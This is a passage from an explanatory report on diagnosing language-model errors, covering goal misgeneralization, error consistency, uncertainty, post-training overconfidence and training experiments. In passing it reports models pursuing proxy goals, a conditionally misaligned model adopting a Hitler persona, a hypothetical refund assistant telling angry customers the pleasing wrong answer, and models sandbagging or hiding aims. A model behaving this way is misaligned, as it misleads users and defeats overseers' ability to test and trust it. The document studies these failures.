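One could argue that these models have habits triggered by context rather than objectives. The word "objective" implies a stable aim, and a tendency that appears on fishing trips but not on road trips hardly seems like one.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from one of the original game agents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right region of the maze. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the top-right corner. It went to the corner in some mazes and the cheese in others, so it had not simply replaced the goal "cheese" with the goal "corner". Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the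 point where the paths split, predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese".

But the same study found behavior that looks more like pursuit of a goal than a fixed reaction. Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer of the network tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers changed a single number in one of those channels, the agent often went to the place the altered number indicated and ignored the real cheese. It couldn't have memorized a route there, because the target existed only in the altered signal. The edit didn't work for every location and worked better near the usual route to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that context affects which one it pursues.

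Shah and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining a goal through behavior. A model's behavior in a setting is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. Their definition explicitly does not require the model to represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. Under this definition, "the assistant pursues customer approval" is a prediction that the assistant will find the pleasing answer in new conversations, including ones where that answer is not 60 days.

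That reply works only if the goal predicts something new. If we assign a model a different goal in every context, we can describe any behavior afterward without being able to predict it. For the CoinRun agent, the goal "move right" correctly predicted what it would do at a wall it could walk through. Conditional misalignment meets this standard only partly. Given a cue, the models misbehaved on subjects far removed from their training data, which a narrow coding habit would not predict. But nobody predicted that an instruction *against* unexpected characters would trigger the Hitler persona, and a learned association with the words of the instruction seems to explain that better than any goal.

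Knowing where the behavior appears matters more for fixing it than what we call it. Suppose the refund assistant quotes 14 days in all of the staff's calmly worded tests but gives angry customers the wrong answer. Whether we say that it aims to please or that angry messages trigger an old habit, the shop still needs to test it with angry messages and train it on correct replies to them.

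## What the pattern of errors reveals

Before the shop runs any new training, it can learn from the wrong answers it already has. It can ask the assistant each question many times to see whether the answer changes, and check how much probability the model assigns to "60 days". If it trains the assistant on conversations in the order they arrive, it can also check whether one day's errors predict the next day's. These checks take less work than training experiments, but different causes often produce the same pattern of errors.

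### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that fails a question may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by splitting a model's error on each question into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average. A model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its total error, over all questions, that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, for a model that never changes its answer to a question, to 1, for a model whose error comes entirely from variance.

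Suppose a model gets each of two four-option questions right 10 percent of the time. Its wrong answers to the first question are all the same option, while its wrong answers to the second are split evenly among the three wrong options. If each answer is written with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the rest, the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared distance between any wrong answer and the right one is then 2, so the average squared error on each question is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. The model's average answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) on the first question and (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) on the second, so the squared bias is $0.9^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.62$ on the first and $0.9^2 + 3 \times 0.3^2 = 1.08$ on the second.

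| Wrong answers | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one option | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Spread evenly over three | 1.80 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

A model that is right only 10 percent of the time has an error-incoherence well below 1 even when its errors are evenly spread, because it avoids the right option quite consistently. In this squared-error version, the score also rises with accuracy. When all errors fall on one option, the score equals the share of right answers, so a model that is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.90. Comparing two models' scores is therefore misleading unless their accuracy is similar.

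The refund assistant gave the old period in 120 of 200 answers. If it gets the same 120 questions wrong every time, its error-incoherence is 0, and the shop should look for something those questions have in common. If it gives the old period 60 percent of the time on every question, its error-incoherence is 0.40. But the score also depends on how the model turns its evidence into an answer. When seven in ten help pages are out of date, a model that gives each answer in proportion to the evidence for it scores 0.30, and one that always gives the most likely answer scores 0.

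### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested three leading reasoning models from summer 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers per question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each. Their main results use a version of the split based on cross-entropy, the usual training loss, but the squared-error version gave similar patterns.

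On every task, errors were less consistent where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer than median reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence than those with shorter reasoning, though accuracy was similar. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect and slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

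Hägele and colleagues found mixed results on model size. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error). The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

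Averaging several answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. The researchers confirmed this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. In the worked example with evenly spread errors, averaging 32 answers at a time would cut the variance from 0.72 to about 0.02 and the error-incoherence from 0.40 to 0.02. The averaged answer would still be wrong, so a fall in error-incoherence does not show that a model is closer to the right answer.

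### Why a consistent error need not mean a wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues equate errors dominated by bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. But a missing fact, a misleading cue or a stale source can also make a model repeat the same wrong answer. The image classifiers that followed a misplaced box and the Llama 2 models whose answers were most accurate for 2019 both made systematic errors, and neither result requires a wrong objective. The calculation also assumes that every question has one certain right answer. If the shop's staff grade against outdated pages, the assistant's correct answers will count as bias.

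Errors in the same direction can have several causes. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 play poker and write down its estimates and its decision rule before each move. Of 1,928 decisions, 731 were wrong. The errors all went in the same direction but came from three sources of comparable size. In some, the model worked out the numbers correctly and then overrode its own rule because the hand seemed weak. A tester who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model had a single goal of avoiding risk.

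A wrong goal can also produce inconsistent answers, as when the assistant tells the accountant 14 days and an upset customer 60. If the shop varies the customer's tone when it repeats the question, it will count the difference in answers as variance, even though one goal explains both.

The study varied sampling and prompts but not training runs. In classical statistics, researchers estimate bias and variance across many training runs, so chance errors from a single run count as variance, but if only one trained model is tested, those errors count as bias. In the advertiser simulation from the section on noisy and changing data, each firm settled on its own wrong estimate, which would look like pure bias to anyone watching only that firm. Across all 2,000 firms, most of the error was variance because some estimates were too high and others too low.

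The shop could therefore fine-tune several copies of the assistant, each with the data in a different random order. If only some copies still output "60 days", the error depends partly on chance in training. If all of them do, the cause is probably something they share, such as the data, the reward or the original model, but the shop still won't know which.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) has several models judge the same transcripts under several prompts. It divides the variation in squared error among the transcript, the item judged, the model, the prompt and their combinations. A developer can use this breakdown to judge whether switching models or rewording the prompt is likely to help. An error that all the models share could still come from a gap in the training text they have in common.

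### Criticism and replies

The most detailed criticism of the study is a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. One objection is that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it hides how much error there is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes almost no errors, yet its error-incoherence is close to 1. RobertM sees no reason to conclude that such a model would not coherently pursue harmful goals. One of the paper's authors replied below the post that this would still be a better position to be in, because any unintended goal would vary between copies of the model and over time.

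RobertM also argues that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a *propensity*, an inclination to do something else. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment missed the target because they could not follow the algorithm, and nothing suggests that they had another goal. The author found this distinction confusing, since a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That answer may be good enough for predicting what a model will do, but not for choosing a remedy, because a bigger network might fix a lack of ability and still leave a wrong goal in place.

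They also disagreed about scale. RobertM pointed out that errors stayed equally consistent or became more consistent as models grew in most of the experiments on model size. With the Gemma 3 models, this happened in four of five groups of questions. The author replied that two of the three results in the paper's main figure on scale show the opposite. But one of those is the imitation experiment, and the other is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organizations by intelligence and coherence, so neither is much evidence about the errors of real language models. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the evidence better.

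The authors accepted part of the criticism, and one wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The measure does not cover how often a model errs or whether its errors within a single answer are related. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so a skilled player could look incoherent.

RobertM thought the paper ignored models that hide their aims. The author replied that such a model would consistently produce an unwanted outcome and so count as biased. That is true only if the test includes situations where the model acts on those aims. The models with conditional misalignment in the previous section gave almost no bad answers without a cue, so this measure would also have missed the problem if the test lacked that cue.

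*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the stronger finding, on reasoning length. A short argument may support only one or two options, while a long one can make more of them seem plausible. If so, longer reasoning would go with more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model answered them. The comparison within each question does not rule this out. A tester who compares error-incoherence between two types of question should therefore check that the model reasons for about as long on both.

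*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a test to separate three causes of error. An agent may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have the information and still choose badly. The post suggests repeating the relevant information just before the decision and, separately, giving the agent a way to ask for more. Failures that persist after both changes would point to the agent's values as the cause. The post reports no results. A reminder of the 14-day rule also hints at the answer the tester wants, so a model that aims to please might improve even if it hadn't forgotten the rule.

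### Telling missing knowledge from real ambiguity

Repeating a question shows whether a model's answers vary, but not whether better knowledge would settle the answer. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate uncertainty due to missing knowledge (epistemic) from uncertainty inherent in the text (aleatoric) for single tokens. For example, knowing the relevant fact is enough to complete "Vänern is the largest lake in", but "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, however much the model knows.

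Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word in ordinary text, so the researchers used a larger model as a reference. In one pairing, they ran a small model with 7 billion weights and a large one with 65 billion on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. If the small model's prediction for a token was uncertain and the large model's was nearly certain, they counted the token as knowable. If both predictions were uncertain, they treated it as roughly unknowable.

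They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity as input, to predict these labels from the small model alone. They first made the task easier by leaving out borderline tokens. They also grouped tokens by how uncertain the small model was, so that a probe could not succeed just by measuring the model's overall uncertainty. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes trained on Wikipedia still scored above 0.8 on other text, such as code.

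The *in-context learning test* takes a prompt, adds one of the small model's own guesses at the next token, and then repeats the prompt. A model that lacked the fact should tend to accept the guess as new information and repeat it confidently. If many continuations are natural, seeing one of them should not make the model certain of it. The test tries several guesses and uses the lowest resulting uncertainty. It predicted a larger model's confidence better than chance, without needing that model at test time or a trained probe.

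Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their large models also lack knowledge, which makes some labels wrong. For the shop, a larger model that had never seen the current refund policy would also be unsure, so the method would label the refund period unknowable even though one dated help page would settle it. A larger model trained on the outdated pages might be confidently wrong. The method also starts from tokens on which the small model is unsure, so it cannot explain a confident error.

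In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) estimated the two kinds of uncertainty without a larger model. They tracked both through the written reasoning of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They estimated uncertainty from missing knowledge by how much the probability of the next token would change if the model's weights changed slightly, and uncertainty from inherent randomness by the spread of the predicted probabilities.

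The shape of these curves predicted whether a model would get a grade-school math problem right, with an AUROC of up to 0.807. On logic puzzles, the predictions for two of the five models were close to chance. Uncertainty tended to fall more steeply when the reasoning was correct. The measure of missing knowledge, used alone, predicted errors slightly less well than either measure of randomness. The method can therefore flag answers that are likely to be wrong, but the study does not show that it can identify the cause.

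### How post-training hides doubt

An assistant that weighs the shop's conflicting pages should give "60 days" a probability of about 0.7, while one that repeats a stock phrase should give it one near 1. The shop could use this difference only if the model's probabilities still reflect its evidence. Findings from 2026 suggest that they often don't after *post-training*, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

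*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion weights with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens was at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, while the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase.

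They then sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error. In the post-trained models, 68.4 percent of these errors were "rigid", meaning that the model kept producing the same false answer. It is unclear how many repetitions made an error rigid, since another analysis in the paper uses errors that recurred in at least five samples. The figure also covers only confident errors, which made up 5 to 16 percent of the post-trained models' wrong answers.

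Answers chosen for their high probability can also be expected to repeat often. If an answer has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the model will produce the whole answer about 81 percent of the time. The increase in the number of confident errors is more informative, and so is the failure of *semantic entropy*, a standard warning sign that measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in post-trained ones.

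A missing fact may therefore lead to varied guesses in a base model and to one consistent error after post-training. The error moves from variance to bias even though the missing fact is the same, which is another reason not to treat bias as a sign of a wrong goal.

Part of the effect comes from the prompt. Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, without the usual chat formatting, and again counted confident errors.

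| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The researchers conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but the counts hardly support that. Removing the chat format eliminated 49 percent of the increase in confident errors in Mistral-7B, 66 percent in Qwen3-8B and 85 percent in LLaMA-3-8B. The weights still matter, since the plain-prompt counts are 4 to 14 times those of the base models. The exact multiples are less certain, because the post-trained Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison and 924 in this one. Testers who want to measure an assistant's uncertainty should probably try a plain prompt as well as the usual chat format.

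The wording of an answer is a poor guide too. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one that left out what the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". Of roughly 520 wrong answers, 75.3 percent contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

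That figure depends on a strict definition of a hedge. Answers with "likely" or "generally" counted as unhedged, as did plain statements. Only 2.1 percent of the wrong answers used strong words such as "definitely". The two raters agreed only moderately on this coding at first, but agreed fully after rereading the definitions and repeating it. The models were also told to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. The study included no base models, so it cannot show that post-training caused the lack of hedges.

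Still, comparing complete and incomplete questions helps examine unresolved uncertainty. When a question left out essential information, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of cases and otherwise mostly guessed. They hedged 27.3 percent of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3 percent of those to complete ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. A reader could not have told from the wording whether the model lacked knowledge or the question lacked information. Wrong answers contained hedges more often than right ones (24.7 against 11.1 percent), but hedging only weakly distinguished wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.56.

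### When reasoning goes wrong

A model's written reasoning gives more evidence about an error than its final answer alone. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (June 2026) proposed in *How Language Models Fail* that reasoning can fail in two ways. In *committed failure*, a model settles on a wrong path early. In *persistent uncertainty*, it never settles, and doubt builds up until the end. Here "persistent" refers to doubt within one answer, not to an error that survives training.

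The researchers measured a model's uncertainty about each token and trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from these measurements. They did this for the first 128 tokens of the reasoning, for several longer stretches up to 2,048 tokens, and for the full reasoning. If an early stretch predicted wrong answers better than the full reasoning did, they classified the case as committed failure because, in their view, the later tokens only added noise. Of 23 combinations of model and benchmark, some split by difficulty, 14 showed committed failure and the other 9 showed persistent uncertainty.

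The evidence for two separate processes is thin. On average, using the best early stretch improved the prediction score by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in most of the committed cases the difference could have been due to chance. Thoria and colleagues report a positive difference in all 14 committed cases, but they had required one to classify a case as committed. Each label also applies to a model on a particular benchmark, not to a single error. The open model GPT-OSS-20B, for example, fell into one group on grade-school math and the other on competition math.

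When the researchers sampled 15 answers per question from three models on GPQA, disagreement between answers predicted failure much better than token-level doubt did, with scores of about 0.78 and 0.42. This held even for the model they had classed as committed, although in theory a model that commits early to a wrong path should just repeat the error. It is therefore still worthwhile to ask the refund assistant the same question several times. If it does commit early to "60 days", the cause could be an outdated fact, a misleading word in the question or a proxy goal.

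### Testing a model on data in time order

All these methods examine a model whose weights stay fixed. If a developer keeps training a model as new data arrive, the order of its errors can show whether it adapts at the right speed. For a simple tracker, a positive correlation between successive errors means that it corrects too little, and a negative correlation means that it corrects too much (see the section on noisy and changing data).

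Suppose the shop uses a language model to quote the price of second-hand headphones and trains it every night on that day's sales. The test then works as follows:

1. Keep the sales in time order, with one batch per day.
2. Before training on a day's batch, have the model quote a price, and subtract the quote from the average sale price.
3. Train on the batch once and move on to the next day.
4. After a few hundred days, calculate the correlation between each error and the next.

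With 400 days of data, a well-tuned model's correlation should fall between about −0.10 and +0.10 in 95 percent of cases.

The shop has to record the error before training, because a network can memorize a batch and then appear to have predicted it. The error also needs a sign, and the usual training loss treats a quote that is too high the same as one that is too low. That loss also rises when questions are hard, so a run of hard days would produce a positive correlation even in a well-tuned model. For a question with two possible answers, the shop could subtract the average probability the model gave to "14 days" from the share of that day's cases in which "14 days" was right.

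Shuffling the data invalidates the test, because the price no longer drifts from one batch to the next. A learner with a gain of 0.5, which is ideal for the drifting market in the earlier example, would show a correlation of about −0.25 on shuffled data and seem to overcorrect. The test is also invalid on a second pass through the data, because the model has already trained on the sales it is supposed to predict.

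A real network has no single gain and may update one fact quickly and another slowly, so the shop should test each type of question separately. Many training algorithms also carry part of each update into later steps, which can itself create correlations.

The average error needs a separate check because the standard correlation ignores any constant error. A model that always quotes $10 too little could pass, and so could an assistant that always says "60 days" while the policy stays at 14.

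Earlier demonstrations of this test used filters for engineering and biology, with known equations and few hidden values. Its use on language models is derived from theory, and those demonstrations don't show how reliable it would be there or whether anyone has already tried it. Even if the test works, a positive correlation would show only that the model corrects too slowly, perhaps because the learning rate is too low or the weights have lost plasticity.

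## Training experiments that separate the explanations

When the pattern of errors fits several causes, the shop can change one possible cause, retrain the assistant and see whether the number of wrong answers drops from 120. For a fair comparison, it should start every run from an identical copy of the assistant and use the same new test questions. It should also train one copy for just as long without the change, because extra training alone can shift some errors. It should repeat each run a few times, because chance can affect whether a particular copy goes wrong.

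The table covers six such changes. Its predictions follow from the mechanisms in the earlier sections, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Change | Capability limit | Unresolved uncertainty | Misgeneralized objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data of the same kind | Errors soon level off | Errors fall if data were scarce, but not if the data are noisy or from the wrong region | Errors stay, because the proxy goal fits the new data too |
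| Distinguishing examples | Little change, or a fix only for near-copies of the examples | Errors fall quickly if the examples supply the missing evidence | A few examples do little, but many consistent ones remove the errors |
| A few correct demonstrations | Little change if the ability is missing | Errors fall only if the demonstrations settle the answer | Errors may fall fast, because the ability is there |
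| A larger model, or one trained afresh, on the same data | Size helps a network that was too small, and a fresh start helps one with stuck weights | Errors stay | Errors stay or grow |
| Resetting part of the weights | Errors fall if those weights were stuck | Errors stay | Errors tend to return with retraining |
| A scoring rule that rewards abstaining | Errors stay, unless the model can tell which answers are doubtful | Errors turn into abstentions | Errors stay, because the model is not in doubt |

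### More data and different data

The shop can estimate the effect of more data without collecting any by training copies of the model on 250, 500 and 1,000 of its checked conversations and comparing their errors. If errors are still falling at 1,000, scarce data is a likely cause. If errors stay flat, the result is much less informative, because it could result from a capability limit, noisy data, data from the wrong region or a proxy goal. The main confound is training time. A copy that goes through 1,000 conversations once gets four times as many updates as one that goes through 250, so the shop should repeat the smaller sets until every copy gets the same number of updates.

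An improvement can also affect too few inputs to show up in the average. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a rule that lowers the loss by $\Delta$ on a share $\pi$ of inputs lowers the average loss by only $\pi\Delta$. If 1 percent of test questions come from angry customers with broken electronics, fixing every error on those questions lowers the overall error rate by at most one percentage point, so the shop should score such groups separately.

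Since at least 2019, researchers have diagnosed model failures by training on a small amount of different data. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took networks that did well on a standard dataset but badly on a harder "challenge" dataset, trained them further on a few challenge examples, and tested them on both datasets. If the gap closed and performance on the standard dataset held, they attributed the gap to a lack of variety in the original training data. If neither score changed, they attributed it to the model. If performance on the standard dataset fell, the two datasets probably conflicted or one of them contained a misleading regularity.

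All three outcomes occurred. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some challenge examples had the words "and true is true" added to the second sentence, and training on 100 of these closed more than 90 percent of one network's gap. Misspelled words stayed difficult, even for a version of the network that processed single characters. For sentences about quantities, training on 100 examples closed the whole gap for one network and 750 for another, but both got worse at the original task.

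That last result illustrates the main confound of distinguishing examples. A program with three simple rules scored above 80 percent on the quantity questions, so the networks had probably learned similar rules instead of arithmetic. The procedure has also given unclear results on a newer model. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied it to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, with 100 to 300 altered questions about tables, and found that the change in inputs hurt performance.

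The 2019 method separates a gap in the data from a weakness in the model, but ambiguous evidence and a proxy goal both count as gaps in the data. To tell those two apart, the shop has to vary the number of training conversations in which pleasing the customer conflicts with stating the policy, using for example 5, 20, 80 and 320. A model that only lacked evidence should correct its error after a few consistent examples, whereas agents in two of the three mazes described earlier kept their proxy goal until about a tenth of the training levels contradicted it.

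### Revealing an ability or teaching it

To find out whether the assistant already has an ability, the shop trains a copy on one to twelve correct answers and tests it on other questions. A large gain from so little training suggests that the assistant already had the ability. But the copy may have learned it from those answers, and this is hard to rule out.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that a gain alone cannot settle the question, whether it comes from examples or from rewards. In their terms, training *elicits* a capability if it makes an answer more frequent that the model could already produce in a realistic number of attempts. It *creates* one if it brings new answers within reach. For reward training that holds the model near its starting point, the standard formula for the odds between answers $a$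 and $b$ is

$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}\; e^{(R_a - R_b)/\beta}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after training, $R$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to where it started. Suppose a right answer has a probability of 0.1 percent, a single wrong answer has the rest, and the right one earns one point more. With $\beta = 0.2$, training raises the right answer to 13 percent. With $\beta = 0.1$, it reaches 96 percent. A developer who saw only the jump to 96 percent might well think that the model had learned something new, although it could already produce the answer about once in a thousand attempts.

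One precaution is to sample many answers before training. If a model gives a particular answer 0.1 percent of the time, about 3,000 samples are needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Sampling works for long answers such as programs, which a model is unlikely to get right by luck, but it works poorly for the refund period, because a model that chooses at random between 14 and 60 days will be right half the time.

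Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information the model takes from its training examples. Their *excess description length* is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the loss is in bits, so is the total. Suppose a model already predicts the same refund period for all electronics but assigns equal probability to 14 and 60 days. Its loss is one bit on the first example and zero on the rest, so the total is one bit. If forty kinds of product each had their own period, unrelated to the others, the total would be forty bits.

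The theory predicts that eliciting an ability takes few bits, with each further example adding less. It also predicts that teaching a new ability takes many bits, and that the information gained per example can rise at first, while the model is still learning the parts of the skill. *Bits That Count* reports these patterns in several families of language models, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning, and finds that a single example can sometimes elicit much of a model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues also describe an experiment in which teaching models a skill such as multiplication in advance cut the information they later needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure depends on what a model has already learned.

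*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how much new information fine-tuning can add by training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights. This recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred 32-bit weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, so they probably didn't store a complex new skill.

A bit count near zero does not distinguish noise from a capability limit. When labels are random, the measure is close to zero because nothing the model learns helps with new examples. By the same formula, it is also close to zero when a pattern exists but the network cannot learn it. Learning the answer format also adds bits, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

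The refund period is a single fact worth about one bit, so training can teach it as easily as it can bring out knowledge the model already had. A demonstration that says headphones have a 14-day refund period could fix the error in a model that never knew the policy. The shop should therefore test something the demonstrations don't supply, for example by showing correct answers about laptops and then asking about an electric toothbrush. Even a correct answer about the toothbrush shows only that the model could connect it to the laptops once it had the fact.

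A model may also withhold an ability that it has. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that one correct demonstration restored full performance in models that were doing this, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were withholding nothing.

### Larger, fresh and partly reset networks

To test the effect of size, the shop fine-tunes a larger model from the same family on the same thousand conversations. Fewer errors would point to a capability limit. The main confound is that larger models usually store more facts from pretraining, so the larger one may make fewer errors only because it has stored the fact that headphones count as electronics. The shop can check this by giving the smaller model that fact in the prompt. If its errors then disappear, the smaller model lacked the fact but had enough capacity to use it. Errors that increase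 with model size need another explanation, such as the larger Codex models' closer imitation of buggy code.

To test whether the error comes from the state of the weights, the shop takes the model from before any fine-tuning and trains it on everything the current assistant saw, including the old conversations, in one shuffled run. Leaving out the old conversations would make the result ambiguous, because they may have taught the 60-day answer. The shop should also train a second copy on the same data in the original order, to separate the effect of the fresh start from the effect of shuffling.

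A reset is a more local version of the same test. The researcher replaces one group of weights with fresh values, retrains on the same data, and does the same with a group of similar size elsewhere as a control. Dong's experiment with attention weights followed this design. A reset also erases what those weights had stored, so an error may disappear because the old rule is gone, even if the weights could have changed without the reset. Teaching the original network an unrelated skill that uses the same weights would help check this, since stuck weights should slow that learning too.

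### Rewarding the model for abstaining

In the remaining experiment, the shop trains one copy with no penalty for wrong answers and another with a penalty large enough that a doubtful answer is expected to score worse than abstaining. Stating the penalty in the prompt is unlikely to be enough. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models still typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions.

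Training worked much better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty for errors, about 15 percent of its answers were wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5 points, fewer than 2 percent were wrong, and the model abstained on 5 to 10 percent of easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of hard ones. On competition-style mathematics, a penalty of 10 points cut a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34 percent.

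The experiment can eliminate errors without revealing their cause, because the model may learn to abstain on everything. The puzzle model did this with a penalty of 20 points. *KARL* (2026) describes how this happens even at a penalty of one point. Early in training most answers are wrong, so abstaining scores better than answering. Once all the model's responses to a question are abstentions, they earn the same reward and learning stops. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

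The shop therefore has to check which questions the model abstains on. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) divides test questions into those the original model answered correctly and those it got wrong. Abstaining mostly on the questions the original model got wrong shows that the model can recognize its doubtful answers, while abstaining equally often on both groups shows only that it has become more cautious.

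Even well-placed abstentions do not prove that the evidence was ambiguous. The statements in each puzzle determine who is lying, so the errors came from limited skill, yet they still disappeared. Asking again can help distinguish limited skill from ambiguous evidence. When the model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues gave it the same puzzle again, which raised accuracy from 77.5 to 92.5 percent. Repetition can help a model that sometimes finds the right reasoning, but it can't establish which of two contradictory help pages is current.

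### Error against data and model size

Instead of comparing two models or two datasets, a developer with a larger budget can train a whole series and fit a curve to the results. The usual *scaling formula* is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. $E$ is the *floor*, the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) gives the common interpretation, that $E$ is the randomness of natural text itself.

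Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the formula to 240 training runs that they reconstructed from a chart by Hoffmann and colleagues. They obtained

$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

For a model with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, $E$ is 1.82 and the size and data terms are each 0.36. Increasing either the number of weights or the amount of data tenfold would reduce the loss by about 0.20. If the size term were much larger than the data term, the developer would have reason to suspect a capability limit. A large data term would suggest that there were too few examples. If almost all the loss were in $E$, neither more weights nor more data would help much.

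The floor is the least certain part of such a fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated it at 1.69 from largely the same data. Besiroglu and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to a fitting program that stopped too early. The difference of 0.12 is a third of the size term in the example.

Even a completed experimental program may not reveal the error floor. The table gives invented error rates, in percent, for two series of models. The first follows $40/N^{0.1}$, which has no floor, and the second follows $20 + 20/N^{0.226}$, which has a floor of 20 percent.

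| Model size (smallest = 1) | No floor | Floor of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 37.3 | 37.1 |
| 4 | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| 8 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 24.2 |

Over the first four sizes, the curves never differ by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. A test with 200 questions has a standard error of more than three points, which is too large to distinguish them. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) finds the same problem more generally. When it fitted a formula with a floor to curves whose true floor was zero, the fitted floor's share ranged from 0.01 to 0.98, depending on the curve's shape. The choice of formula also affects the estimated floor. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the usual formula gave a substantial floor for program code, while a rival formula gave one near zero.

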